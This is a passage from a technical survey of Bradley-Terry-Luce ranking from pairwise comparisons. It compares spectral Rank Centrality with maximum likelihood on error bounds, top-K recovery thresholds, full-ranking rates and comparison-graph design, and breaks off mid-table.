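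Their proof requires the extra density because of how it bounds errors that pass from one item to another. It follows these errors through two steps of the random walk, from an item to its opponents and then to their opponents. At the required density, two items have about np² = log n opponents in common, and the two-step walk spreads the errors evenly over the items.

Jang and colleagues suspected that the density condition reflected a real weakness. They compared Rank Centrality with Spectral MLE in simulations of 500 items, with K = 10 and a gap of 0.1 on the weight scale. At p = 0.25, both methods reached a success rate of 100% as L increased. At p = 0.025, Spectral MLE came close to 100%, but Rank Centrality did not reach that rate at any L they tried.

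Chen, Fan and colleagues then proved that the condition is unnecessary for both Rank Centrality and the MLE with a ridge penalty. If the dynamic range is bounded and p is at least a sufficiently large multiple of log n / n, a constant times n log n / Δ² comparisons are enough for either method. The probability of failure is then at most of order 1/n⁵.

This result rules out a difference in the order of the required number of comparisons, but it doesn't contradict the simulations. The theorem applies only when p is a large enough multiple of the connectivity threshold, with the multiple left unspecified, and p = 0.025 is only twice the threshold for 500 items. The proof also requires every item to have between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average number of opponents. With an average of 12.5 opponents, more than a dozen of the 500 items would typically have fewer than half that number. Rank Centrality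 may well need more data than Spectral MLE on such a graph.

Above the required density, the theorem depends on p and L only through their product. An organiser with 1,000 items and 691,000 comparisons could give each item about 14 opponents and compare each of those pairs 100 times, or give each item 691 opponents and compare each of those pairs twice. Chen, Fan and colleagues varied p and L in simulations while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed, and the entrywise error hardly changed.

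### Leaving one item out

The theorem rests on an entrywise bound. For both methods, Chen, Fan and colleagues prove that the largest error in any weight, divided by the largest weight, is at most a constant times

√(log n / (npL)).

Once this is below half the gap, the top K must be right.

To see why such a bound is difficult to prove, consider the error in the spectral weight of one item, m. Because the estimated weights are stationary under the random walk, this error is the sum of three parts:

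- noise from m's own comparisons
- a fraction of m's own error, because the walk sometimes stays at m
- a weighted combination of the errors of m's opponents

The noise consists of many independent results, so it is of the right order even for whichever of the n items has the most noise. The coefficient on m's own error is below 1, so moving that term to the other side of the equation changes the bound only by a constant factor.

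The opponents' errors cause the difficulty, because m's results also affect its opponents' estimates. If an essay wins more often than it should, the estimated weights of the essays it beat tend to fall, so their errors may add up instead of cancelling. A worst-case bound on the sum of these errors is possible but too loose on sparse graphs.

The leave-one-out argument gets around this dependence in four steps.

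1. Imagine a second analysis that replaces everything random about item m with its expected value, including which opponents it meets. The data on all the other pairs stay the same.
2. The estimates from this second analysis do not depend on m's actual opponents or results, because it never used them.
3. Relative to these estimates, m's actual opponents are a random sample of the items, so their errors average out.
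4. The two analyses give nearly the same estimates, because only about 2/n of all comparisons involve m. The errors of m's opponents must therefore nearly average out in the original analysis too.

Repeating the argument for every item gives the entrywise bound. The n imaginary analyses serve only to show that the original estimates are accurate. Nobody has to carry them out, which would require knowing the true weights.

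The proof for the MLE is longer because its scores are not the stationary distribution of a fixed random walk. Chen, Fan and colleagues study gradient ascent on the penalised log-likelihood, starting from the true scores, which again is possible only in a proof because those scores are unknown. They also consider n hypothetical runs, one for each item, in which that item's data are replaced by expected values. They prove that all the runs stay close to the true scores at every step. After enough steps, the original run is almost exactly at the penalised MLE, so the same bound holds for it.

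### Maximum likelihood without a penalty

The ridge penalty in this proof ensures that gradient ascent converges at a known rate. The information in a comparison falls exponentially with the difference in scores, so without a penalty the log-likelihood can be almost flat far from the true scores. Chen, Fan and colleagues left open whether the penalty was necessary, but in their simulations the unpenalised MLE had a similar entrywise error to the penalised one.

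Chen, Gao and Zhang proved that the penalty is unnecessary. They first show that, with a very small penalty, no estimated score is off by more than a constant. This bound is far from optimal, but it lets them show that the scores maximizing the likelihood within a fixed distance of the truth lie strictly inside that region. These scores are therefore a local maximum of the log-likelihood, and since it has no other, they are the ordinary MLE.

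Because the MLE is near the truth, the curvature of the log-likelihood there also has a lower bound. A different version of the leave-one-out argument, without gradient ascent, then gives the optimal rates. The root-mean-square error is at most a constant times 1/√(npL). The rate for the largest error in any one item's score is greater by a factor of only √(log n), which is about 2.6 for 1,000 items. The root-mean-square bound alone would allow that error to be greater by a factor of √n, or about 32.

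The guarantee now covers the MLE without a penalty, which many analysts use, so they no longer need to choose λ. It still requires the dynamic range to be bounded and p to be at least a sufficiently large multiple of log n / n.

### The constants that remain open

If the entrywise error is at most C√(log n / (npL)), keeping it below Δ/2 takes 2C² n log n / Δ² comparisons in total. For 1,000 items and a gap of 0.1, this is 1.4 million comparisons if C = 1 and 35 million if C = 5. Chen, Fan and colleagues do not specify C in their theorem, or how far p must exceed the connectivity threshold.

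An error bound with an explicit constant can still be too loose to help. Negahban and colleagues give such a bound for the average error of an MLE restricted to the true dynamic range. With a dynamic range of 2 and 691,000 comparisons of 1,000 items, their bound on the root-mean-square error is 5.7, but the restriction alone keeps this error below 2.

Assuming a bounded dynamic range also hides large factors. Chen, Fan and colleagues extend their theorem to wider ranges, where the sufficient number of comparisons grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights for the spectral method, and with its fourth power for the penalised MLE. A dynamic range of 2 corresponds to a ratio of 7.4, so these factors are about 55 and 3,000. For the spectral method, the theorem also requires p to be at least a constant times the fifth power of this ratio times log n / n. Even if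 that constant were 1, meeting this condition with a dynamic range of 2 would take at least about 276,000 items.

These factors probably reflect the proofs more than the estimators. Negahban and colleagues simulated 400 items with a weight ratio of 10, about 60 opponents per item and 32 comparisons per pair. The average errors of both methods nearly matched the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit on the error of unbiased estimators. That result concerns average error, so it is only indirect evidence about the top K.

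Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, prove a guarantee that depends less strongly on the dynamic range and covers non-uniform designs. The number of comparisons and the connectivity it requires both grow only with the square of the weight ratio. However, the sufficient number of comparisons on an Erdős–Rényi design has an extra factor of log² n, which is about 48 for 1,000 items.

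For the MLE, Chen, Gao and Zhang also determined the leading constant for large n. With that constant, the requirement for K = 10 in the example is nearly 7 million comparisons, about ten times the figure in the table, even if all 1,000 scores lie within 0.1 of each other.

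## Is maximum likelihood more accurate than the spectral method?

The MLE is more accurate than the spectral method unless all the scores are equal, provided there is enough data for the large-sample formulas to apply. Both methods need the same order of comparisons to find the top K, and Chen, Fan and colleagues call both optimal in this sense. Chen, Gao and Zhang worked out the constant factors and found that the MLE has the smallest constant any method can have, while the spectral method has a larger one. The difference is a few per cent when the scores are close together, but it can reach a factor of five when they are spread out.

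### The exact threshold

For large n, a method succeeds or fails at finding the exact top K according to whether

npLΔ² / V(κ)

is above or below

2(√log K + √log(n − K))².

Here V(κ) is the method's effective variance, which grows with the dynamic range κ. The MLE finds the right K items with probability tending to 1 if the ratio exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage. If the ratio falls short by any fixed percentage, every method fails with probability at least 95% on some set of scores with that gap and range. The spectral method's threshold has the same form but a larger V. Chen, Gao and Zhang also prove that the spectral method fails below its own threshold when K grows with n, so the larger V is not due to a loose proof.

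The threshold comes from the largest errors in the estimated scores. The estimated score of an item near the boundary has a roughly normal error with variance V/(npL). Among the K top items just above the boundary, the largest underestimate is about √(2 log K) standard errors. Among the n − K items just below it, the largest overestimate is about √(2 log(n − K)) standard errors. The estimated top K is correct if the gap Δ exceeds the sum of these errors, and squaring this condition gives the formula.

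Suppose we want to identify the top half of 1,000 items, with a gap of 0.1 and a dynamic range of 2. According to the formula, the MLE needs 14 million comparisons and the spectral method needs 22 million.

The proof that no method can do better requires L, the number of comparisons per pair, to be at least of order (log n)⁸, which is about 5 million for n = 1,000 items if the constant is 1. Chen, Gao and Zhang need this condition to apply a central limit theorem to the largest of many dependent errors, and they know of no other tool that would work. The guarantee for the MLE holds even with one comparison per pair.

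### Where the larger constant comes from

The two effective variances are

V_MLE(κ) = max n / [Kσ'(κ₁) + (n − K)σ'(κ₂)]

V_spec(κ) = max n[Ke^(κ₁) + (n − K)e^(−κ₂)] / [Kσ(κ₁) + (n − K)σ(−κ₂)]²,

where each maximum is over non-negative κ₁ and κ₂ that add up to at most κ. The formulas describe the opponents of an item at the boundary. Nearly all of the top K score κ₁ above it, nearly all the other items score κ₂ below it, and a few items sit at the boundary itself. The MLE's variance is the inverse of the average Fisher information in one of the boundary item's comparisons. If all the scores are equal, this information is 0.25 and both variances are 4.

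For K = n/2 and κ = 2, the spectral method does worst when the stronger half of the items is 2 above the boundary and the weaker half is at the boundary. The average information is then (0.105 + 0.25)/2 = 0.1775, so V_MLE is 5.63. V_spec has numerator (e² + 1)/2 = 4.19 and denominator ((0.881 + 0.5)/2)² = 0.690², so it is 8.80. The spectral method therefore needs 56% more data than maximum likelihood.

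The loss comes from the factor w_i + w_j, by which the spectral method multiplies each pair's excess of observed over expected wins. If the boundary item has weight 1, this factor is 8.4 for opponents who score 2 higher and 2 for opponents of equal strength. A comparison with a stronger opponent provides less than half as much information as one with an equal opponent, but the spectral method gives it four times as much influence. Weaker opponents cause a much smaller loss. If the other half of the items scored 2 below the boundary instead, the factors would be 1.14 and 2, and the spectral method would need only 5% more data than the MLE.

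Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that V_spec is always larger by using Jensen's inequality, here in the form that the mean of a square is at least the square of the mean. Pick an opponent at random with probability proportional to its weight, and let X be the boundary item's chance of beating it. For any κ₁ and κ₂, the spectral expression divided by the MLE expression equals

E[X²] / (E[X])².

This ratio is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if X is the same for every opponent, which requires κ₁ = κ₂ = 0. When κ is positive, the MLE's maximum lies elsewhere, so the spectral variance is strictly larger. In the example, X is 0.119 with probability 0.881 and 0.5 with probability 0.119. Its mean is 0.165, its mean square is 0.0423, and the ratio is again 1.56.

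The difference grows quickly with the dynamic range, as these values from the two formulas show.

| Dynamic range κ | MLE, K = n/2 | Spectral, K = n/2 | MLE, K = n/4 | Spectral, K = n/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 4.91 | 4.76 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 5.63 | 8.80 | 7.08 | 7.65 |
| 3 | 6.78 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 9.52 | 50.6 | 13.2 | 37.4 |

At κ = 2, the spectral method needs 56% more data than maximum likelihood to identify the top half, 8% more for the top quarter, and about 1% more for the top ten of 1,000 items. When the top group is small, few items can be stronger than the boundary item. In the worst case, nearly all of that item's opponents then have the same strength, so the uneven weighting hardly matters.

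### Errors on individual items

A comparison of worst cases leaves open whether the spectral method might be better on some other set of scores. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, rule this out for large samples by deriving the error of each item separately. The MLE's error for item i is approximately

Σ_j (observed wins over j − expected wins over j) / (Fisher information in all of i's comparisons).

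The spectral method's error has the same form as the maximum-likelihood error, but with each pair's contribution multiplied by w_i + w_j in both the numerator and the denominator. Both errors are approximately normal. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that no item has a smaller variance under the spectral method than under maximum likelihood. The spectral method's average squared error is larger unless all the scores are equal.

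These formulas give the spectral method's typical loss of accuracy, which is smaller than its worst-case loss. If the scores are spread evenly over the dynamic range, the spectral method's squared errors exceed the MLE's by the following percentages.

| Dynamic range | Average over items | Weakest item | Strongest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 18% | 3% |
| 4 | 51% | 134% | 4% |

The spectral method loses the most accuracy on the weakest item because many of that item's opponents are much stronger, and the method gives those comparisons too much influence. For the strongest item, w_i + w_j varies by at most a factor of two across opponents, so the extra variance stays below 12.5% however wide the dynamic range is. The spectral method therefore sacrifices little accuracy when only the few best items matter, but it can be much less accurate than maximum likelihood when the whole field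 needs accurate scores.

For 100 essays with 20 comparisons each and scores spread evenly over a range of 2, the formulas predict a root-mean-square error of 0.48 for the MLE and 0.50 for the spectral method. The difference is too small to matter much in practice.

Gao and colleagues also prove that no estimator can improve on the MLE's average error, even if it is told roughly what the true scores are. An estimator that knows a small neighbourhood around the true scores still has a worst-case average squared error there at least as large as the MLE's, up to a factor that tends to 1, provided that the neighbourhood is much wider than the typical error of 1/√(npL). If the neighbourhood were too narrow, an estimator could beat the MLE by ignoring the data and reporting the centre.

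Gao and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with one comparison per pair and scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With 1,000 to 5,000 items and 500 repetitions, the average errors of both methods closely matched the formulas, and the MLE's error was smaller. However, the comparison graphs were dense: with 1,000 items, each item was compared with about 870 others. The simulations therefore provide little evidence about how accurate the formulas are when each item has only 20 comparisons.

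### When some of the top K may be wrong

Exact recovery is a demanding goal, and the difference between the methods also affects how many mistakes they make when they fall short of it. Chen, Gao and Zhang call npLΔ²/V(κ) the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If K is a fixed share of n and the SNR is large, the share of the top K that the MLE gets wrong is at most about

exp(−SNR/8).

This follows from placing a cut-off halfway between the two groups. An item at the boundary is on the wrong side only if its error exceeds Δ/2, and a normal error with variance V/(npL) does so with probability roughly exp(−SNR/8). The MLE's own cut-off is the score that separates its top K from the rest. Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that this cut-off makes at most twice as many mistakes as any fixed one.

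At an SNR of 40, the formula gives a wrong share of 0.7%. Doubling the data squares that share, reducing it to 0.005%. Because the decline is exponential, a moderate difference in variance can produce a large difference in mistakes. With K = n/2 and κ = 2, data that give the MLE an SNR of 40 give the spectral method an SNR of only 25.6 and a wrong share of about 4%, six times the MLE's. Chen, Gao and Zhang also prove a matching lower bound, so no method can improve on the MLE's rate in the worst case.

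The formula needs a correction when K is much smaller than n. The general bound on the share of wrong items is, up to a constant factor,

exp(−½[√SNR/2 − log((n − K)/K)/√SNR]²),

where a negative quantity in the square brackets counts as zero. The correction makes it harder to get most of the top five right than to get most of the top quarter right. Suppose that 1% of the lower-scoring items in a field of 1,000 end up above the cut-off. For the top quarter, this means seven or eight intruders among 250 places. For the top five, it means about ten intruders competing for five places.

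Raising the cut-off keeps out some of the wrong items, but raising it above the winners' scores doesn't help. The largest of nearly n errors must therefore be smaller than the gap Δ, which requires an SNR above 2 log n, or about 14 for 1,000 items and 28 for a million. For the top quarter, the share of wrong items tends to zero as long as the SNR grows, however slowly.

For exact recovery, the order is reversed. With 1,000 items, the threshold is an SNR of 30 for the top five and 48 for the top quarter. A larger group has more members near the boundary, and exact recovery fails if even one item is misplaced, though that error barely changes the share of misplaced items.

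### Why an earlier experiment found no difference

Chen, Fan and colleagues reported almost identical results for the two methods in a simulation of top-K recovery. The simulation used only two score values, one for the top K items and one for the rest, so the dynamic range equaled the gap.

With only two values, the spectral method cannot do badly. If the gap is small, all the items have nearly the same weight, so w_i + w_j is nearly constant and the two methods have nearly the same variance. If the gap is large, both methods find the top K easily. Chen, Gao and Zhang repeated the experiment with n = 200, K = 50, p = 0.25 and L = 20, averaging over 100 repetitions for each gap between 0.01 and 0.55. The curves for the two methods again almost coincided. Even at the largest gap, the variances given by their formulas differ by only 1% to 2%.

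They then kept the same design, which has about 100,000 comparisons in total, and tried three less uniform sets of scores.

- In the first, the items formed four groups with equal scores inside each group. The top 50 consisted of two groups that were either 1 or 4 apart.
- The second also had four groups, with scores of 10, 6, 6 − Δ and 0, but it varied how many items were close to the boundary.
- The third drew nearly all the top 50 scores at random between 6 and 10, and nearly all the others between 0 and 6 − Δ.

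The MLE had a smaller share of wrong items in all three, and a higher probability of finding the exact top 50.

These experiments confirm that the MLE is more accurate, but the difference would be smaller in most applications. The scores ran from 0 to 10, and a difference of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1. At that range, with K = n/4, the worst-case variances are about 170 for the MLE and 14,000 for the spectral method. Essays or chess players of similar standard would be much closer to the top rows of the tables.

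### A spectral method that matches the MLE

The spectral method's disadvantage comes from one choice in the random walk, and it is possible to change that choice. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*, study random walks in which each win of j over i adds

1 / (d · f_ij)

to the probability of moving from i to j. The number f_ij is the same in both directions and can be different for each pair. Any positive choice of f_ij preserves detailed balance, so with unlimited data the walk still gives the correct weights. With finite data, the choice affects the variance. If every pair has met equally often, Rank Centrality corresponds to using the same f_ij for all of them.

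The variance of every item is smallest when f_ij is proportional to w_i + w_j. This cancels the unwanted factor, and the variance is then the same as the MLE's. The true weights are unknown, so Fan, Lou and colleagues propose a two-step estimator:

1. Run the ordinary spectral method to get preliminary weights.
2. Set f_ij to the sum of the preliminary weights of i and j, and run the spectral method again.

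This is essentially the second round of the procedure Maystre and Grossglauser use to reach the MLE. The new result is that, in large samples, two rounds are enough to remove the whole loss of accuracy.

Fan, Lou and colleagues prove their guarantee for an estimator that computes the preliminary weights from a small part of the data, whose share shrinks to zero as the data grow, and the final weights from the remainder. In practice, people would use all the data in both steps. This makes f_ij and the final weights dependent, a case the proof does not cover. In the paper's simulations, this version gave almost identical results to the MLE.

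Another of their simulations had 50 items with scores spread evenly from −2 to 2, and 12,000 comparisons of two to five items at a time. Using the ideal f_ij, calculated from the true scores, shortened the average confidence interval for rank by 1% for the 8th item, 13% for the 20th and 20% for the 30th. The items near the top gained least, as the variance formulas predict, although they also took part in more comparisons in this design.

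The theory also covers schedules fixed in advance, but each item must then have many more than √(n log n) opponents (about 83 for 1,000 items). With a random schedule, a power of log n opponents per item is enough, even if each pair that meets is compared only once.

### What remains of the trade-off

Speed used to be the main argument for the spectral method. Fan, Lou and colleagues point out that it needs only one leading eigenvector, which is quick to compute. Computing the MLE by gradient ascent takes more memory and requires a suitable step size.

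This advantage is smaller when the MLE is computed with a better algorithm. Newman's iteration needs no step size and can converge in a few passes through the data. Each step of the random walk also takes one pass through the compared pairs, so the spectral method's running time depends on how many steps the walk takes to converge.

That number can be large when some items have far fewer opponents than others. Because Rank Centrality uses the same divisor d for every item, a walk with d = 100 has at most a 5% chance per step of leaving an item with five opponents. Fang and colleagues describe a 2018 remedy, Accelerated Spectral Ranking, which uses a faster walk and then corrects its stationary distribution to recover the same estimate. For example, one can use each item's own number of opponents as the divisor and then divide that item's final weight by the same number.

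The two-step estimator takes about twice as much computing time as Rank Centrality. For a few thousand items, any of these calculations takes little time compared with collecting the comparisons. Saving computing time is therefore a poor reason to use unweighted Rank Centrality when scores are widely spread, because making up for its larger variance could take several times as many human judgements.

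## How accurately can the whole order be recovered?

Recovering the whole order is harder than finding the top K, because every gap between neighbours matters instead of just one. Chen, Gao and Zhang derived the minimax rate in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, assuming that neighbouring items are roughly β apart in score and measuring error as the number of inversions divided by n. When the scores spread widely, the rate depends on Lpβ. If Lpβ is below 1, a typical item ends up about 1/√(Lpβ) places from its true position. If it is above 1, most items are in the right place, and the remaining error falls exponentially as the data grow.

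### An easier version with Gaussian results

Suppose that a comparison reports a margin instead of a winner. For each compared pair, the result is θ_i − θ_j plus normal noise with variance s². Each item takes part in about np comparisons, so the error in its estimated score has a variance of about s²/(np), and the error in the difference between two scores has twice that variance. Two neighbours change places if this error exceeds their gap β, which happens with probability of roughly

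exp(−npβ²/(4s²)).

The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore npβ²/s². With n = 1,000 items, p = 0.5 and s = 1, a spacing of β = 0.1 gives a ratio of 5, and neighbours are ranked in the wrong order about 6% of the time. A spacing of 0.01 gives a ratio of 0.05. The standard error of a score is then 0.045, which is equivalent to four or five places in the ranking.

Sorting the maximum-likelihood scores achieves the minimax rate here. As with the top K, the lower bound comes from an easier problem, in which the analyst knows all the scores and the positions of all the items except two. The best rule for ordering those two fails with about the probability above, and summing these failure probabilities over all pairs gives the bound.

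### Why only close opponents count

Under the BTL model, a comparison between very unequal items provides almost no information. Chen, Gao and Zhang give an example with four players whose scores are 201, 200, 199 and 0. If the top two never meet, their results against the third player help to separate them, but their results against the last player don't, because both win every time.

The Fisher information about item i from all its comparisons is about

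Lp Σ_j σ'(θ_i − θ_j).

If consecutive scores are β apart, this sum samples the curve σ' at intervals of β. The area under the curve is 1, so the sum is close to 1/β for an item far from both ends of the list. The total information is then about Lp/β, however many items there are. With β = 0.01, all the potential opponents together provide about as much information as 400 potential opponents of the item's own strength would, and adding more items at the top or bottom would barely change that.

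In the Gaussian version, the information about an item was np/s², and multiplying it by β² gave the signal-to-noise ratio. Here the information is Lp/β, so the ratio is (Lp/β) · β² = Lpβ. Doubling the spacing β quadruples the Gaussian ratio but only doubles this one, because it also halves the number of close opponents.

This argument fails if the whole list is so narrow that every item is a close opponent of every other. The full theorem therefore uses the ratio

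Lpβ² / max(β, 1/n).

When β is below 1/n, this ratio becomes npLβ², which has the same form as the Gaussian ratio. For 1,000 items with β = 0.0005 (so the scores span only 0.5), L = 20 and p = 0.5, the ratio is 0.0025, which gives a typical error of 20 places, up to a constant factor. The simpler formula 1/√(Lpβ) would give 14 places, because it assumes that each item has 2,000 close opponents when there are only 999.

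### From estimating positions to telling neighbours apart

With β = 0.01 and the same L and p, Lpβ is 0.1. An item's score has a standard error of √(β/(Lp)) = 0.032, which corresponds to 1/√(Lpβ) = 3.2 places. At this noise level, ranking amounts to estimating a continuous quantity, because an item's position is its score measured in units of β. Ignoring the ends of the list, where items have fewer close opponents, a normal approximation gives about 1,500 inversions among the 499,500 pairs, or 0.3%.

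With β = 0.4, the ratio is 4. The task is now to tell neighbours apart, and the exponential factor in the error is exp(−Lpβ/4) = 0.37 for items away from the ends. The normal approximation behind this factor gives an 8% chance that two neighbours are ranked in the wrong order, and a 0.2% chance for items two places apart.

The theorem does not cover this second example. It requires p to be much larger than β log n, so that each item's close opponents are well connected to each other. For 1,000 items at this spacing, β log n is 2.8, but p is a probability and cannot exceed 1. An item's eight nearest neighbours would provide about 70% of the information about it, and about four of the 1,000 items would meet none of their eight. The scores would also span 400 points, far more than in any realistic application.

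A ratio of 4 is possible under the theorem's conditions if β stays at 0.01 and L rises from 20 to 800. This increases the number of comparisons from 5 million to 200 million and reduces the number of inversions from about 1,500 to about 80. Placing every item correctly would require Lpβ/4 to exceed log n, which means at least 1.4 billion comparisons.

Smaller projects are usually in the noisy regime. For 100 essays with 20 comparisons each and scores spread evenly over a range of 2, the standard error of 0.48 from the previous section implies that about a fifth of all pairs are in the wrong order.

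### Ranking in leagues

Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that an algorithm modelled on football leagues achieves the minimax rate. It uses about √(L log n) of each pair's L comparisons as preliminary games, then works in four steps.

1. Form the leagues. An item is "dominated" by an opponent if it lost almost all their preliminary games. Items with few dominating opponents form the top league. The algorithm removes them and repeats the procedure on the rest, until the few that remain join the last league.
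2. Fit a local MLE for each pair of neighbouring leagues, using the remaining games. The fit includes the leagues just above and below, because items near a boundary have close opponents there, but it leaves out pairs with one-sided preliminary results. The local scores determine the order of any two items in the same league or in neighbouring ones.
3. For items at least two leagues apart, put the one from the higher league first.
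4. Count how many other items each item beats according to these decisions, and sort by that count.

The last step is necessary because scores from different local fits are not comparable. Chen, Gao and Zhang prove that the number of inversions in the final order is at most eight times the number of wrong pairwise decisions.

Using the same comparison graph to form the leagues and then to fit the scores could bias the result. The proof avoids this problem because league membership depends almost entirely on which distant items were compared, whereas the local fits use only close pairs. The guarantee requires L to be much larger than log n, since the preliminary comparisons must reliably show which items are close. It therefore does not apply to data with one comparison per pair.

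### Is the global fit worse?

A single MLE for the whole list is harder to compute when the scores spread widely, because the log-likelihood then curves much more in some directions than in others, and gradient methods converge slowly. Moving all the scores slightly away from the centre hardly changes the differences between close items. It changes the differences between distant items more, but the results of those comparisons were already predictable. The log-likelihood is therefore nearly flat in this direction, although it falls steeply if a single item moves far from its place.

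The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Chen, Gao and Zhang cite a bound on it that grows exponentially with the dynamic range nβ. This bound is too high when the items are exactly evenly spaced, because chains of close items link the top of the list to the bottom. A rough calculation for that case gives a condition number that grows with the square of the range, reaching about 150 at a range of 50. Within a few neighbouring leagues, the range is bounded and so is the condition number.

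A badly conditioned problem can still have an accurate solution, though it is slow to solve. Chen, Gao and Zhang simulated 1,000 evenly spaced items with β between 0.001 and 0.05, giving dynamic ranges from 1 to 50. They used 50, 75 or 100 comparisons per pair, of which 10, 15 or 20 were preliminary, and averaged the results over 50 datasets for each setting. The global MLE and the league algorithm had almost the same ranking error, and the spectral method was much less accurate. Leagues two or more apart were in the right order in every run.

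The computing times differed more. The global MLE's time rose rapidly with β, while the league algorithm's rose at first and then levelled off. The league algorithm was slower than the global MLE when the spread was narrow, because with four leagues or fewer a local fit can be as large as the global one. The spectral method was the fastest.

The theorem's rule for choosing the size of the leagues counts pairs in which one item won between 99.75% and 99.99% of the preliminary games. No such share is possible with 10 to 20 games, so the simulations used a different rule.

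The results suggest that the global MLE is also optimal for widely spread scores, but this remains unproved. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Yanxi Chen, 2023) shows that with enough data, the MLE's error depends on the score differences between items that are compared, not on the range of the whole list. This helps if the schedule pairs only items of similar strength, but an Erdős–Rényi design also pairs the strongest items with the weakest. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) proves a bound for any fixed schedule, but it still assumes a bounded dynamic range κ and includes a factor of e^κ, which is about 22,000 for a range of 10.

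### What if the scores are not evenly spaced?

The theorem requires the difference between any two scores, divided by the number of places between them in the ranking, to lie between β and a fixed multiple of β. Scores drawn at random do not satisfy this, even if every value in the range is equally likely. With 1,000 such scores, the smallest gap between neighboring scores is on average a thousandth of the mean gap, and the largest is more than seven times the mean.

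For general scores, Chen, Gao and Zhang conjecture that the error can be found by summing, over all pairs, the approximate probability that normal errors reverse the pair's order. The table shows the resulting expected number of inversions per 1,000 items, ignoring the ends of the list, for evenly spaced scores and for scores drawn at random with the same average gap β.

| Lpβ | Even spacing | Random spacing |
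|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,530 | 1,780 |
| 1 | 340 | 560 |
| 4 | 81 | 280 |
| 10 | 13 | 180 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 130 |
| 40 | 0.004 | 89 |

The spacing greatly affects the error when data are plentiful, but hardly at all when they are noisy. With random spacing, some neighbours are always almost tied, so the error falls only in proportion to 1/√(Lpβ). The exponential regime therefore depends on assuming a minimum gap. The remaining inversions involve items of nearly equal quality, so they matter little unless exact ranks are needed.

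Real skills are often unevenly distributed too. In *Estimation of Skill Distributions*, Jadbabaie, Makur and Shah (2020) estimated the weights with Rank Centrality and then smoothed them into a distribution. They found that skills were concentrated in the 2003 cricket World Cup, where two teams dominated and the others were roughly equal, but were more spread out by 2019. Chen, Gao and Zhang suggest using such estimates to adapt the size of each league to the local density of scores, but leave this to future work.

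Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, prove an upper bound that allows unequal gaps. It also covers other S-shaped curves and answers that a privacy mechanism has flipped at random with known probabilities. Their bound on the share of pairs in the wrong order is a constant times the average, over all neighbouring pairs, of

exp(−C · npL · gap²),

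with a further factor in the exponent for the flipped answers. The dynamic range must be bounded, however, so the gaps shrink as items are added. For 1,000 items evenly spread over a range of 2, with L = 20, p = 0.5 and no flipping, the exponent is only about 0.04 if C = 1. The average is then 96%, so the bound says almost nothing about the noisy regime.

Other results do not assume the BTL formula. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) assumes only that the better item in every pair wins with at least some fixed probability above one half. This is a strong assumption for neighbouring items, since under the BTL model the better of two items spaced 0.01 apart wins only 50.25% of the time. The paper establishes the minimax rate in Kendall's tau distance, but the estimator that attains it is generally too slow to compute, and the efficient alternative is only nearly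 optimal.

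## How does the choice of which pairs to compare affect the error?

Two schedules with the same number of comparisons can produce very different errors, depending on how well they connect the items. The standard error of an estimated score difference behaves like the electrical resistance between two points in a network, so a weak link can keep the error large no matter how much data is collected elsewhere. The results so far mostly assumed an Erdős–Rényi design, where every pair is equally likely to be compared and weak links are rare. When some pairs are far more likely to be compared than others, the MLE keeps nearly the same guarantee, but the spectral method can become less accurate with more data.

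### Comparisons as resistors

The comparisons can be treated as an electrical network in which each comparison is a one-ohm resistor between two items. The effective resistance R between items i and j is the voltage needed to drive a current of one ampere from i to j through the whole network. If all items have equal scores, the MLE's estimate of θ_i − θ_j has a variance of about 4R in large samples. The factor of 4 is the inverse of 0.25, the Fisher information in a comparison of equal items. When scores differ, each resistor's conductance is proportional to the information in its comparison, which is low when the winner is predictable. Yanxi Chen points out that this weighted resistance equals the Cramér–Rao bound on the variance of the estimated difference.

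Resistances in series add, so if A met B ten times and B met C ten times, the resistance between A and C is 0.2, the same as from five direct comparisons. For parallel paths, the conductances add. If A and C have each met the same twenty opponents once, they are connected by twenty parallel paths of resistance 2, which together have the same resistance as ten direct comparisons. By Rayleigh's monotonicity law, adding a resistor never increases the resistance between any two points.

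Suppose that only 10 comparisons link two large groups, all between items of equal strength. With unlimited data inside each group, the resistance there vanishes, leaving ten parallel resistors with a combined resistance of 0.1. The estimated offset between the groups then has a variance of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.63. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 400 such comparisons. The compared items should also be similar in strength, because ten comparisons between items whose scores differ by 3 would leave a standard error of 1.5.

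The same thing can happen with 100 essays from two schools if 990 of the 1,000 comparisons are within a school. The standard error of the difference between two essays' estimated scores is then about 0.6 if they come from the same school and 0.9 if they come from different schools. A hundred times as many within-school comparisons would reduce the standard error within a school to 0.06, but the standard error between schools would stay above 0.63. Nearly all of that remaining error would shift one school's essays up or down together relative to the other's.

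### Average error and the shape of the graph

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) worked out how the shape of the comparison graph affects the average error in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*. They use a scaled Laplacian, a matrix that assigns to any set of scores the squared difference between the two items' scores, averaged over all comparisons. Its smallest non-zero eigenvalue, λ₂, is the spectral gap. The gap is small when the graph has a bottleneck or is long and thin.

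With N comparisons of n items and a bounded dynamic range, the MLE's expected total squared error is at most a constant times n/(λ₂N). No choice of pairs can bring the worst-case error below a constant times n²/N, so a choice is rate-optimal if λ₂ is of order 1/n, the largest order possible.

The table gives their bounds for several schedules that spread the comparisons evenly over the chosen pairs. The last column shows how many comparisons each schedule needs to match the average error of a round robin. It is calculated from the effective resistances, assuming 100 items of equal strength and plentiful data.

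| Schedule | Order of the total squared error | Comparisons needed, relative to a round robin |
|---|---|---|
| Round robin | n²/N | 1 |
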